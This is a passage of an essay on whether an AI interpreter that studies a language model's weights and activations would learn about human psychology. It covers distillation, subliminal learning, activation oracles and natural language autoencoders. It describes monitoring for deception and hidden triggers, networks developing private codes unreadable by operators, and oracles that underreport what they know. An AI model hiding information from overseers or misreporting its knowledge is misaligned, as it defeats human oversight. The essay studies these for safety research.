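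Many of the 6 bits, however, reflect knowledge of spelling and grammar rather than knowledge of people. A predictor improves a great deal just by learning which words are common, that verbs agree with their subjects, and that an open quotation will later close. Suppose that the spelling, grammar and word frequencies in E would alone reduce the loss from 10 bits to 4.2. Everything else in E, including all its psychology, then accounts for the last 0.2 bits.

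Psychology could easily account for less than that, because it affects few tokens. If one token in a hundred depends on how somebody reacts, and knowing about people saves 3 bits on each of those, the average saving is 0.03 bits per token. An explanation with an ε of 1 could lack all of this knowledge and still meet its target. The lower bound requires the explanation to include psychology only when ε is below 0.03, and by then the explanation must be almost perfect on everything else. A low average still isn't reassuring, because an attempt to manipulate someone would depend on some of these rare tokens.

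Current methods are far less accurate than that. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, the loss rose to that of a model given only a tenth as much computing power in its initial training. The rest of GPT-4 was still running in that test, so the features did not produce even those predictions on their own.

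The other extreme is an explanation with no errors. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that if an explanation's *Kolmogorov complexity* (the length of the shortest program that produces it) is lower than the model's by more than a fixed constant, the two must give different outputs for at least one input. An explanation that matched a language model on every input would therefore be about as long as the shortest program equivalent to the model, and would contain everything the model knows about people. But the theorem guarantees only one mismatch among all possible inputs, so it does not rule out a far shorter explanation that is right nearly all the time. How much psychology such an explanation could omit depends on which errors its users will tolerate.

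### Leaving the data file unread

The lower bound applies only to an explanation that predicts text by itself. An interpreter can avoid it by referring to the weights instead of restating their contents. The documentation for a payroll program describes how the program finds an employee's record and calculates the tax, without listing anyone's salary. Together, the documentation and the salary file account for every payslip. An explanation of a language model might similarly describe the model's mechanisms and treat the rest of the weights as an unread data file.

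Researchers have already produced explanations of roughly this kind for very small models. In a 2021 paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they thought they understood one-layer language models in the way that someone can "look at a large database and understand what it means to query it". They saw no remaining mystery in the algorithm, but the models held far too much for a person to keep in mind. Much of this was simple rules by which one token makes another more likely later in the text. One rule raised the chance of "nes" after a "K" if "Israel" had appeared earlier. A reader has to know that Israel's parliament is the Knesset to make sense of that rule, but an interpreter could document how such rules work without learning this.

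The internal structure of the same models can also reveal errors. A part of the model that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it stores each three-way link as a product of two-way links. An interpreter could deduce all four effects from the structure alone, but would need to know some English to recognize that two of them are mistakes.

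How much this approach keeps out depends on the kind of knowledge. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B, a fairly small language model, recalls which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. The researchers narrowed the lookup down to five layers containing about 50,000 neurons, but could not explain how those layers worked. They came to suspect that there was little to find. In a task of pure memorisation, knowing one fact doesn't help with the others. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers is little help in working out Donovan Mitchell's team. General intermediate concepts are no use in such a task, so the only available explanation is the full lookup table. English plurals, by contrast, usually follow the rule of adding "s", although exceptions such as "child" need memorising. A model that has learned the rule may well contain a feature that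 an interpreter can find and describe.

An interpreter can leave most facts about individuals unread, because nothing else in the explanation depends on them. Psychological regularities are harder to leave out. If the model has learned that people accused of something tend to apologise, that rule may be part of how it computes its output, and an interpreter that describes the computation will describe the rule. Leaving knowledge unread therefore works best for names, dates and teams, which are the least useful knowledge for manipulating anyone.

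*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives a more exact way to measure this. An explanation's score is the number of bits of arbitrary detail it contains plus the number of bits of surprise that remain once someone has it, and lower scores are better. ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, each of the 256 possible input combinations adds one bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits. But the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, and describing this pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise. On this view, a lookup table is an acceptable explanation only if no other explanation has a lower score.

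In an invented set of 1,000 stories, the accused apologises in 900. A table of outcomes takes 1,000 bits. A rule that nine in ten apologise might take 20 bits to write down and would leave 0.469 bits of surprise per story, for a total of 489 bits. An interpreter will get the best score by stating the rule. For 1,000 coin tosses, no rule would improve on the table. Good explanations therefore tend to state general patterns and leave the accidents in the data file, although the patterns may still appear as relations between unnamed features.

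An interpreter could deliberately stop short of the best explanation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide a model into parts whose workings an explanation describes and black boxes that it only runs, and count the dimensions that remain unexplained. Operators could ask for an explanation with a high count, but the count measures only the size of the black boxes, not their contents.

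Whether an explanation with large black boxes is good enough depends on its purpose. Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete account of the mechanisms, from pragmatic interpretability, which aims at particular safety interventions. Some safety questions are mostly about structure. An interpreter might find that a mechanism activates only on one rare pattern of input, which could indicate a hidden trigger, or that the model compares several possible continuations before choosing one. It could report either finding without knowing what the inputs are about.

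Sharkey and colleagues also want to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous thinking, predict how models will act in new situations, and extract what models know about the world. These goals seem to require reading the file. Extracting a model's knowledge is impossible without reading it. Monitoring for deception is nearly as demanding, because a lie is a mismatch between what the model represents as true and what it leads someone else to believe. In the case of the apology circuit, a safety team might want to know whether the model apologises to calm an angry user and then carries on with whatever the user objected to. The algorithm shows only that u leads to v. To answer the question, the team has to know that u concerns blame and v concerns regret, and that the later behaviour contradicts the apology.

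There is also a limit to which patterns an interpreter can reasonably take as given. "The model behaves well whenever the prompt asks it to" is a pattern that training produced, just like the link between Israel and the Knesset. But an explanation that left it unexplained would be useless to a safety team, which needs to know why the model behaves well and whether it will continue to. The interpreter has to decide which patterns to explain, and the ones that matter most for safety often involve how the model treats people. The option of leaving patterns unexplained is a sound reply to the claim that every explanation must include psychology, but a weaker one when the interpreter's job is to find out whether a model deceives or flatters its users.

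### What a limited interpreter can use

The upper bound relies on mutual information, which is plainly the wrong measure of what any real system learns about people, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer can use a fact encoded across trillions of numbers as easily as one stated in plain words. By the data-processing inequality, nothing the interpreter computes from W can carry more information about people than W already does. Measured this way, the interpreter knows as much about people when it receives W as it will after a year of study, and interpretability can never cause leakage.

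Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure for observers with limits. Their standard example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, but someone who cannot break the code learns nothing from them. To capture the difference, Xu and colleagues specify a family V of predictors that the observer is able to use. Let L_V(Y) be the lowest average loss that any of them achieves in predicting Y without help, and L_V(Y|X) the lowest they achieve with X available. The *usable information* that X provides about Y is

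I_V(X → Y) = L_V(Y) − L_V(Y|X).

This has the same form as the lower bound: the loss without help minus the loss with help. If V includes every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. For any realistic V, the data-processing inequality does not hold, because computation can increase usable information. For example, decrypting a message adds no information to it, but lets people read it who couldn't before.

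Suppose the accused apologises in half of a set of stories. Guessing gives a loss of 1 bit per story. A simple predictor that can only look at the raw weights still has a loss of 1 bit, so the weights give it no usable information. Now suppose an interpreter has isolated the feature that marks an approaching apology, and reading it gives the right answer in nine stories out of ten. The predictor's loss falls to 0.469 bits per story, a gain of about 0.53 bits. An observer with unlimited computing power could have gained at least that much from the weights and the stories alone.

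Interpretability thus works much like decryption. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can hold a lot of information about something but little that is usable if the encoding is highly nonlinear. Researchers develop sparse autoencoders and similar tools to turn awkward encodings into features that anyone can read. The better a tool does this, the more information it makes usable, and some of that may be about people. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes a conditional version of the usable information measure that leaves out whatever the observer already knows. Someone could use it to subtract the value of grammar, as in the comparison between 4.2 and 4 bits, and examine what is left.

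The result depends heavily on the choice of V. A family of simple classifiers is enough to show that a feature is easy to read, but a safety case concerns an advanced AI that can spend months on the problem. Usable information for a weak predictor may be close to zero even when a stronger one would learn a great deal from the same weights.

Usable information is always about some chosen target, such as whether Luis apologises. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, instead measure how much an observer can learn from a body of data overall. Among all the programs that run within a time limit, they pick the program P that minimises

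(length of P) + (average number of bits needed to encode the data using P).

The length of the winning program is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that an observer with that much computing time can extract. The other term is *time-bounded entropy*, the part that looks random to the observer. A file of randomly generated passwords has plenty of entropy and almost no epiplexity, because nothing in it helps predict the next password.

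Epiplexity also settles how large E has to be, which the saving of 6 bits per token leaves open because a tiny rule can save many bits. The rule that "u" follows "q" takes very little space to write down but saves bits every time a "q" appears. Finzi and colleagues estimate the size of what a model has learned from its training run. They take the loss on each token just before the model trains on it, subtract the finished model's loss on the same token, and add up the differences. If the gap averaged 0.1 bits over a trillion tokens, the total would be 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes. Finzi and colleagues consider this estimate crude, and it is typically several times higher than the one from a more rigorous method.

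"From Entropy to Epiplexity" compares web text, chess games and small images, and finds that text has the most epiplexity, although even there it is a tiny share of the total information. The paper notes that epiplexity covers structure of every kind, whether or not it is relevant to a given task. The measure can indicate how much an interpreter stands to learn from a language model, but not how much of that is psychology.

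The theory from Finzi and colleagues suggests that predicting human writing can teach a system things about people that no author wrote down. They borrow an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. To predict the name when a murder mystery reveals the criminal, a model has to work out from the evidence who did it, whereas the author may simply have chosen the murderer first and built the story around that choice. A predictor may similarly need to infer jealousy from a few lines of dialogue, a skill the text doesn't spell out.

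Limited computing power can increase what an observer has to learn. In the Game of Life, a simple rule updates the cells of a grid, and repeating it produces shapes that travel and collide. An observer with enough computing power can apply the rule repeatedly and needs to know nothing else. An observer with less has to learn the shapes, their speeds and what happens when they meet. Finzi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained networks to predict many steps of a one-dimensional system of the same type. Networks that had to give the final state directly learned more structure as their compute increased. Networks that could work through the intermediate states did worse than these when compute was low. Above a certain amount of compute, they suddenly did better and learned much less structure, probably because they had learned to apply the basic rule repeatedly.

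An interpreter that can run the target model at will is in a similar position to the networks that work step by step. It can find out what the model predicts Luis will say by running it on the story, without a theory of apologies. If running the model takes too much computation, the interpreter has to find shortcuts, and in a model of human writing many good shortcuts are generalisations about people. But Finzi and colleagues regard the sudden drop in structure as unusual. With natural data and realistic limits on computation, they expect more computing power to reveal more structure, so a more powerful interpreter would probably extract more knowledge of people from the same weights.

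## What people and machines have learned by studying trained networks

In theory, a detailed enough explanation of a model must contain some of what the model knows, but only experiments can show whether a person or machine studying the model learns it. Researchers have tested this with students as different as chess champions and small neural networks, and the results depend heavily on what the students already knew.

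### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It became much stronger than any human player, so it had presumably learned things about chess that people did not know. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find some of this knowledge in AlphaZero's activations and teach it to four grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held world championship titles.

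AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues compared continuations that it preferred with ones that it rated clearly lower, and searched for a direction v that was more active throughout the preferred ones. Formally, they minimised

‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations at step t of the better and the worse continuation. Minimising ‖v‖₁ keeps most of v's entries at zero, so that v picks out something simple. The search used no human labels and no chess vocabulary. A system that had never come across the word "sacrifice" could carry it out.

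Before teaching people, Schut and colleagues tested whether they could teach each concept to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could already play chess but agreed with the finished program on fewer than one in five of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained it to match the finished program's move probabilities on some of these positions and tested it on others. Fifty passes through a small set of positions raised it to a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play. The student had to be able to play already because chess is too complex to learn from so few positions. The test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts, and the grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed it.

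Each grandmaster attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and then attempted new ones based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. The study had no comparison group of players who practised on other puzzles, and Schut and colleagues accept that the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, mentions a bias that would understate what the players had learned, since in the final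 test they often brought up AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

If the improvement is real, some of the world's best chess players learned something new from AlphaZero after about a dozen worked examples each. The researchers used AlphaZero's internals to choose the examples, but the players learned from its moves, without seeing directions in activation space or descriptions of concepts. The players also had a lot in common with AlphaZero. It plays the same game, and *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its activations. A science-only interpreter would have much less in common with the people who wrote a language model's training text.

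### Findings about people and proteins

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) used a network to learn about human behaviour, including what makes people click on a headline. They used embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a whole text. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes their method. A sparse autoencoder turns each embedding into a list of features, and a statistical model selects the features that best predict the outcome. A language model then compares texts that strongly activate a selected feature with texts that don't, and describes the difference.

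The method produces claims that researchers can test, for example that headlines containing a certain concept get more engagement. *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are best at finding concepts nobody thought to look for, and points out that an unreliable feature does limited harm here because testing on real data will expose it. On real datasets, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses as the alternatives Movva and colleagues tried.

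An interpreter that knew nothing about people, or even what a headline is, might discover that an unnamed feature goes with more clicks and use it to pick the more popular of two headlines. The only thing it couldn't do is put the difference between the headlines into words. But to discover the link, it would need click counts, which come from real readers and are not in the language model. The language model supplies a convenient set of features, and the click data connect them to what people do.

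Binz and colleagues used Centaur, their model for predicting behaviour in psychology experiments, to develop a new account of human choice. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from several experts, some more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues gave the data to DeepSeek-R1, a language model, and asked it to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule predicted the choices less well than Centaur did.

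Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed. Centaur's success showed that these choices followed a pattern, whereas choices that neither predicted might have been random. In these cases people had often sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. The researchers therefore changed the rule so that people weigh the experts' reliability and the majority view at the same time. The new rule fitted the data about as well as Centaur and was still simple enough to write down.

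In this case, people learned psychology from a network without examining its internals. They used Centaur to choose which errors to study. The psychologists and the language model studying those errors could see that siding with a reliable expert is sensible. A learner with no idea what an expert is would have had only a list of numbers that the rule got wrong, although it might still have found a formula that fitted them.

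Biologists have also made discoveries by studying a model's internals. ESM-2 is a language model trained on protein sequences, written as strings of letters that stand for amino acids. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on its activations and found thousands of features, many of which matched known biological concepts such as binding sites. Sometimes a feature was active on a protein whose database entry lacked the matching label, which could mean the entry was incomplete. In one case, a separate database confirmed that the protein contained the motif the feature had indicated.

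A science-only AI could interpret ESM-2's features, since it would know biochemistry. ESM-2 learned from protein sequences that evolution produced, and the researchers could interpret its features because they had decades of laboratory results to compare them with. An AI that knew nothing about people would have no such records to check whether a language model's features represent guilt or envy.

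### Learning from outputs alone

A student can also learn what a network knows without being told how the network works. In *distillation*, researchers train one network to reproduce another's outputs. Schut and colleagues taught their student network chess concepts this way.

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a large network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a smaller one to match its probabilities. They removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set, after they corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely.

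It could do this because the teacher's probabilities say more than which digit is correct. Some 8s look a little like a 3, and the teacher gives "3" a slightly higher probability for those. To make such small differences visible, Hinton and colleagues raised the *temperature* T in the formula that turns the teacher's scores z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose only three digits are possible, and an image of an 8 gets a score of 10 for "8", 4 for "3" and 0 for "1". The probability of "3" is about 0.002 at a temperature of 1 and 0.21 at a temperature of 5, so at the higher temperature a picture of an 8 also gives the student a clear signal about what a 3 looks like.

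Filtering an interpreter's training text might therefore not keep it from learning about what was removed. Operators might remove every text about deception and then train the interpreter to match a language model's predictions on the rest. The model would still give some probability to a deceptive reply in many ordinary conversations, and the interpreter might learn from those probabilities much as the small network learned from the 8s.

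*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a stranger effect, in which a "student" language model can pick up a trait from a "teacher" model by training on data that the teacher generated but that has nothing to do with the trait. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a prompt tells the teacher that it is obsessed with cats, and the teacher then continues sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. A student trained only on the numbers sometimes shows a preference for cats too. Researchers have reproduced the effect in several families of models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and small open models from Google and Alibaba.

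The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different starting models. Some simple mathematics shows why a shared start matters. Suppose that both begin with the same weights and that a small change Δ_T turned the starting model into the teacher. On any given input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by roughly JΔ_T, where J is the matrix that describes how outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

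Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T,

and therefore

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

The student's weights move in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the input was about. This result isn't guaranteed if the student starts from different weights, because its J is then different.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind and tested the idea on digit recognition. They trained a network to recognize digits and gave it three extra outputs that played no part in that training. They then trained a second network, with the same starting weights, to match only those extra outputs on images of random noise. The second network classified more than half of real digits correctly, although it had not been trained on digits or their labels. A network with different starting weights did not benefit.

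A later paper, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributes the effect to LoRA, the low-compute method of training small added matrices that Binz and colleagues used to make Centaur. If that is right, transfer through unrelated data depends on how the student is trained as well as on its starting weights. But the digit networks were trained without LoRA, so LoRA can't fully explain the effect.

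This is fairly good news for a science-only interpreter. Its weights would come from training on mathematics and science, so it would not share a starting point with the target model, and number sequences would be unlikely to give it the target's attitudes. Ordinary distillation is still a concern because it doesn't require a shared starting point. Hinton and colleagues' student model was smaller than its teacher and had its own weights.

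An interpreter that learns to predict a target model's activations may also be doing something close to distillation, depending on what it receives as input.

| The interpreter receives | It predicts | What it has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | The target's activations on that text | How the target processes text, up to that layer |
| Activations at one layer | Activations at a later layer | The computation between the two layers |
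| An activation vector | The same vector, from a compressed code | Which patterns tend to occur in the activations |

An interpreter that predicts activations from text is distilling the target. Its network g is trained to minimise the average of ‖g(x) − h(x)‖² over a wide range of human text x, where h(x) is the target's activation at a given layer. To do this, g has to compute whatever the target has computed by that layer. If the target already represents which character in a story has seen the letter, g must represent it too. An interpreter that predicts later activations from earlier ones distils only part of the target, and may learn that one unnamed feature leads to another without learning which words trigger either. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the vector it receives. It learns a useful catalogue of patterns, but it doesn't become a copy of the target because it never has to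 compute anything from text.

### Turning small networks into code

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPS, an interpreter that used no human training data. MIPS analyses small recurrent networks that have learned algorithmic tasks such as adding binary numbers. These networks read their input one step at a time and update an internal state at each step. MIPS converts the internal states into integers, which turns the network into a machine with a finite number of states. It then searches for Boolean or arithmetic formulas that reproduce how the machine moves between states, and writes the result as a Python program.

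MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4, a language model trained on a great deal of human code, solved 30 by writing the programs itself. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 did not, so together they solved 43.

MIPS had no human concepts, yet it recovered algorithms from trained networks. An interpreter evidently doesn't need to know anything about people to do this, at least when the network is small enough. But the networks MIPS studied contained no knowledge about people for it to pick up. A correct algorithm was also enough for prediction in these tasks, whereas a language model's predictions depend on an enormous store of learned associations as well as on its procedures.

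Nobody seems to have turned a whole language model into readable code in this way. MIPS relies on networks whose states reduce to a manageable set of integers, and a language model's activations probably do not. Barez and colleagues report that detailed analysis of the largest models is expensive and sometimes intractable. A science-only AI much more capable than today's systems might do better, but it is hard to tell from MIPS how much better.

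### Explainers that already know human language

*Activation oracles* are typical of today's automated interpreters. Each is a language model, usually a copy of the target model that has been trained further. It receives the target's activations and an ordinary question, such as whether the text is positive, and answers in words.

It is hard to tell whether these systems learn anything from the target. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined a standard test that asks the explainer for a related fact, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. They compared a trained explainer, which saw the activations, with an ordinary copy of the same model that saw only the text and the question. With Meta's Llama, both averaged 64 per cent. With Mistral's Ministral, the explainer averaged 61 per cent and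 the ordinary copy 68 per cent. An explainer can therefore pass by recovering the original text from the activations and answering from its own knowledge. Barez and colleagues call such shortcuts "severe and prevalent".

Researchers have not found an easy way around the problem. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists it among the reasons that activation oracles are hard to evaluate. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tries to control for it in a test of whether explanations reveal the native language of someone who has written an essay in English. The researchers also asked the model directly, in 32 different wordings, to check that it can't or won't give the answer itself.

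To address this problem, Li and colleagues trained a target model on biographies and interviews of fictional people, each with a home country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They then gave an explainer the target's activations on questions about these people. In the strictest version, where the countries, foods and games were also invented so that the explainer could not guess them from a person's name, the explainer scored zero on all six attributes.

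After Li and colleagues trained the explainer on the same invented world, its accuracy rose to between 15 and 33 per cent, depending on the attribute, on questions with at most ten possible answers. But it still scored between 12 and 45 per cent when given activations from a target that had never learned about this world, so its answers evidently came mostly from its own training.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) got a more positive result on a similar test. They trained oracles on about a million varied examples, then asked them about fictional people whom only the target model had learned about. The target's input was only a sentence giving the person's name. Oracles made from open models answered about 14 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with about 5 per cent for untrained copies, and an oracle made from Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. The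 targets got more than 80 per cent right when asked directly.

Some knowledge about individuals therefore passed from the target to the oracle through activations, though most of it did not. The answers were ordinary words such as "pizza", which the oracle had already learned. This may partly explain why the result differs from Li and colleagues' strictest test, where the explainer would have had to produce a word it had never seen. An explainer seems much better at recognising familiar concepts in activations than at learning new ones from them.

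An explainer model can also do much worse when it differs from the model it explains. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to explain Llama's activations, it scored no more than 20 per cent on any of the six standard tasks, while an explainer made from Llama scored between 41 and 84 per cent. Both are general language models that share a great deal of knowledge. A science-only AI would differ from its target far more than Ministral differs from Llama.

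Natural language autoencoders come closer to learning from activations alone, because their main training needs no questions with known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two networks together. One describes an activation in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The reward increases as the rebuilt activation gets closer to the original. After training, the systems accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

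The descriptions can reveal what a model has inferred about the person it is talking to, including gender and occupation. In one investigation, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 kept answering English messages in other languages. The descriptions suggested that it had inferred from slight evidence that a user was a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. An interpreter that read such descriptions would learn how language models guess people's backgrounds, and perhaps some of the cues they use.

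Even so, the method depends heavily on existing knowledge of language. Both networks began as copies of the target, and the one that writes the descriptions produced nonsense until Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it on summaries written by Claude. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) removes another source of human material, the example texts, because its explainer names a feature from its direction alone. But that explainer is also a language model, and it was trained on features that already had explanations.

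The descriptions are also less reliable than they look. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they often have the right theme but made-up details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an independent version of the method in which a description identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, although simple probes classified the same activations better. As the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) suggests, a description can identify an activation without explaining what it means.

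*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that pairs of networks consistently developed private codes in experiments on artificial data with known correct descriptions. The describing network used false wording that its partner had learned to decode. This is a defect for people who want to read the explanations, and it also means that information can reach an interpreter in a form that operators worried about leakage would not recognise. Two networks that knew no English could presumably develop a private code from the start and use it to pass on everything needed to rebuild an activation, without using any words about people.

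An interpreter's answers may also understate what it has learned. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained language models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle trained on an ordinary model's activations named the secret word 94 per cent of the time. An oracle trained on activations from a model with that same secret named it only 35 per cent of the time, although probes could still find the word inside the oracle. Constant exposure to the concept had made the oracle worse at reporting it. Operators therefore could not rely on asking an interpreter whether it had learned about people.

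No published experiment appears to have given a language model to an interpreter that knew nothing about people and measured what it learned about them. MIPS had no human concepts, but its targets contained no knowledge of people. The oracles studied models with a lot of this knowledge but already had plenty themselves. The nearest substitute is Li and colleagues' invented world, where the explainer lacked the concepts it needed and learned nothing that the test could detect. However, that explainer only read activations, with its weights fixed. It could not run experiments on the target, compare thousands of cases or revise its ideas, all of which a science-only AI would do if its job were to explain the model in depth.

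## Whether structure learned from a model counts as knowledge of real people

Suppose a science-only interpreter analyses millions of dialogues inside a language model and finds that feature 812 usually becomes active shortly before feature 3,047. A person who read the passages would see that 812 tracks a character's fear and 3,047 tracks a character obeying someone, but the interpreter has only a reliable link between two numbered features. According to premise 3, this link is usable knowledge of real people. Whether that is true depends first on *grounding*, the connection between an internal representation and the real things it is about.

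To conclude that frightened people comply, the interpreter would have to infer that 812 stands for a state of some living thing, that danger causes that state, and that such creatures exist outside the text. Philosophers have argued for nearly a century about whether anyone could infer such things from relations alone.

### What structure leaves open

The philosopher Bertrand Russell held that physics reveals only the structure of the world beyond our experience, meaning how its parts are related. The mathematician Max Newman (1928) replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that we would then know almost nothing about that world. Two systems have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that two members of one are related exactly when their partners in the other are. Newman's example is a map of who knows whom in a group of people, with a dot for each person and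 a line joining any two who know each other. The map has the same structure as the group, although dots are nothing like people.

But structure is too easy to find. In Russell's logic, any list of pairs counts as a relation, so given enough objects of any kind, someone can always list pairs that give them the structure of the acquaintance map. As *Is Structure Not Enough* summarises the result, on Russell's view observation could establish only how many things the world contains. An interpreter with a complete map of a language model's features would be in the same position if all it could add was that some things in the world are related in the same way.

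Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes another reading, on which structural knowledge is far from trivial. Someone with this knowledge knows how objects are related but not which objects they are. This describes the interpreter better, because it has observed a definite relation, one feature becoming active before another, and lacks only knowledge of what the features stand for.

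Newman also recognized that statements about structure become informative again if people know even one relation directly, and he suggested causal closeness between events as that relation. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that an answer to Newman may also need a notion of natural properties, as opposed to arbitrary groupings. A science-only AI would presumably have both, since it would know about causes from physics and would prefer explanations that mention mass or charge to ones that mention an arbitrary list. It could therefore conclude that some physical process produced the text, and that one kind of event in this process tends to lead to another, but it would not know which kinds of events these were.

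Identifying a few of the objects can be enough to identify the rest. In another of Newman's examples, A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, so the map is a ring of four dots. Someone who has the map without the names can assign the names in eight ways that fit. If they learn which dot is A, two ways remain, because B and D could still trade places. Also learning which dot is B leaves only one way, while learning which is C instead would still leave two.

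Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, studied this kind of ambiguity in trained networks. They taught small networks arithmetic that wraps around at 113, as hours wrap around on a clock, in two artificial languages with no symbols in common. Addition alone can't fix which symbol means which number. On a smaller clock with the numbers 0 to 4, doubling every number turns 1 + 2 = 3 into 2 + 4 = 1, which is also correct. With 113 numbers, there are

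113 × 112 = 12,656

relabellings that keep every sum correct. Networks that learned only addition used nearly the same set of directions for both languages. But when Riemenschneider and Frank read an answer from one language using the other's symbols, they got the right number only 1.1 per cent of the time, about as often as by chance.

Subtraction identifies zero, because any number minus itself is zero. In networks that learned only subtraction, reading across worked 78 per cent of the time for zero and 1 per cent for the other numbers. The task of picking the larger of two numbers rules out every relabelling except the right one. On the small clock, doubling turns "the larger of 1 and 3 is 3" into "the larger of 2 and 1 is 1", which is false. When networks learned this task along with addition, the directions for matching numbers became similar, with an average cosine of 0.84, where 1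 means identical. Reading across still worked only 12.5 per cent of the time, so a network may not fully use relations that remove the ambiguity in principle.

Human writing connects fear with so many other things that few relabellings, perhaps none, would preserve every connection. Symmetry is therefore probably a smaller problem for the interpreter than the lack of any entry for fear in its own knowledge that it could match with 812. The experiment avoided this second problem because both languages described the same numbers.

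### The linguist and the octopus

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. Quine concluded that translators could write incompatible manuals for the language that all fit everything its speakers are disposed to say.

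This *indeterminacy of translation* matters less for safety than for philosophy, because the rival manuals differ on what words refer to but not on how speakers will behave. An interpreter that couldn't decide whether 812 concerns frightened people or frightened stages of people would make the same predictions either way. It is worse off than Quine's linguist for the simpler reason that it never sees the things speakers are talking about, such as the rabbit.

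Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning, which they take to be a relation between words and something outside language. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually cuts in and poses as one of the two people. It handles small talk well, but it can't give the other person useful advice on building a coconut catapult or fending off a bear, because it has never connected "coconut" or "bear" with anything outside the cable.

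The story is less reassuring about leakage. The octopus fails at engineering but passes for a friend, which is the ability a science-only AI is supposed to lack. A science-only AI would also know about levers and projectiles, so it might do better than the octopus with the catapult.

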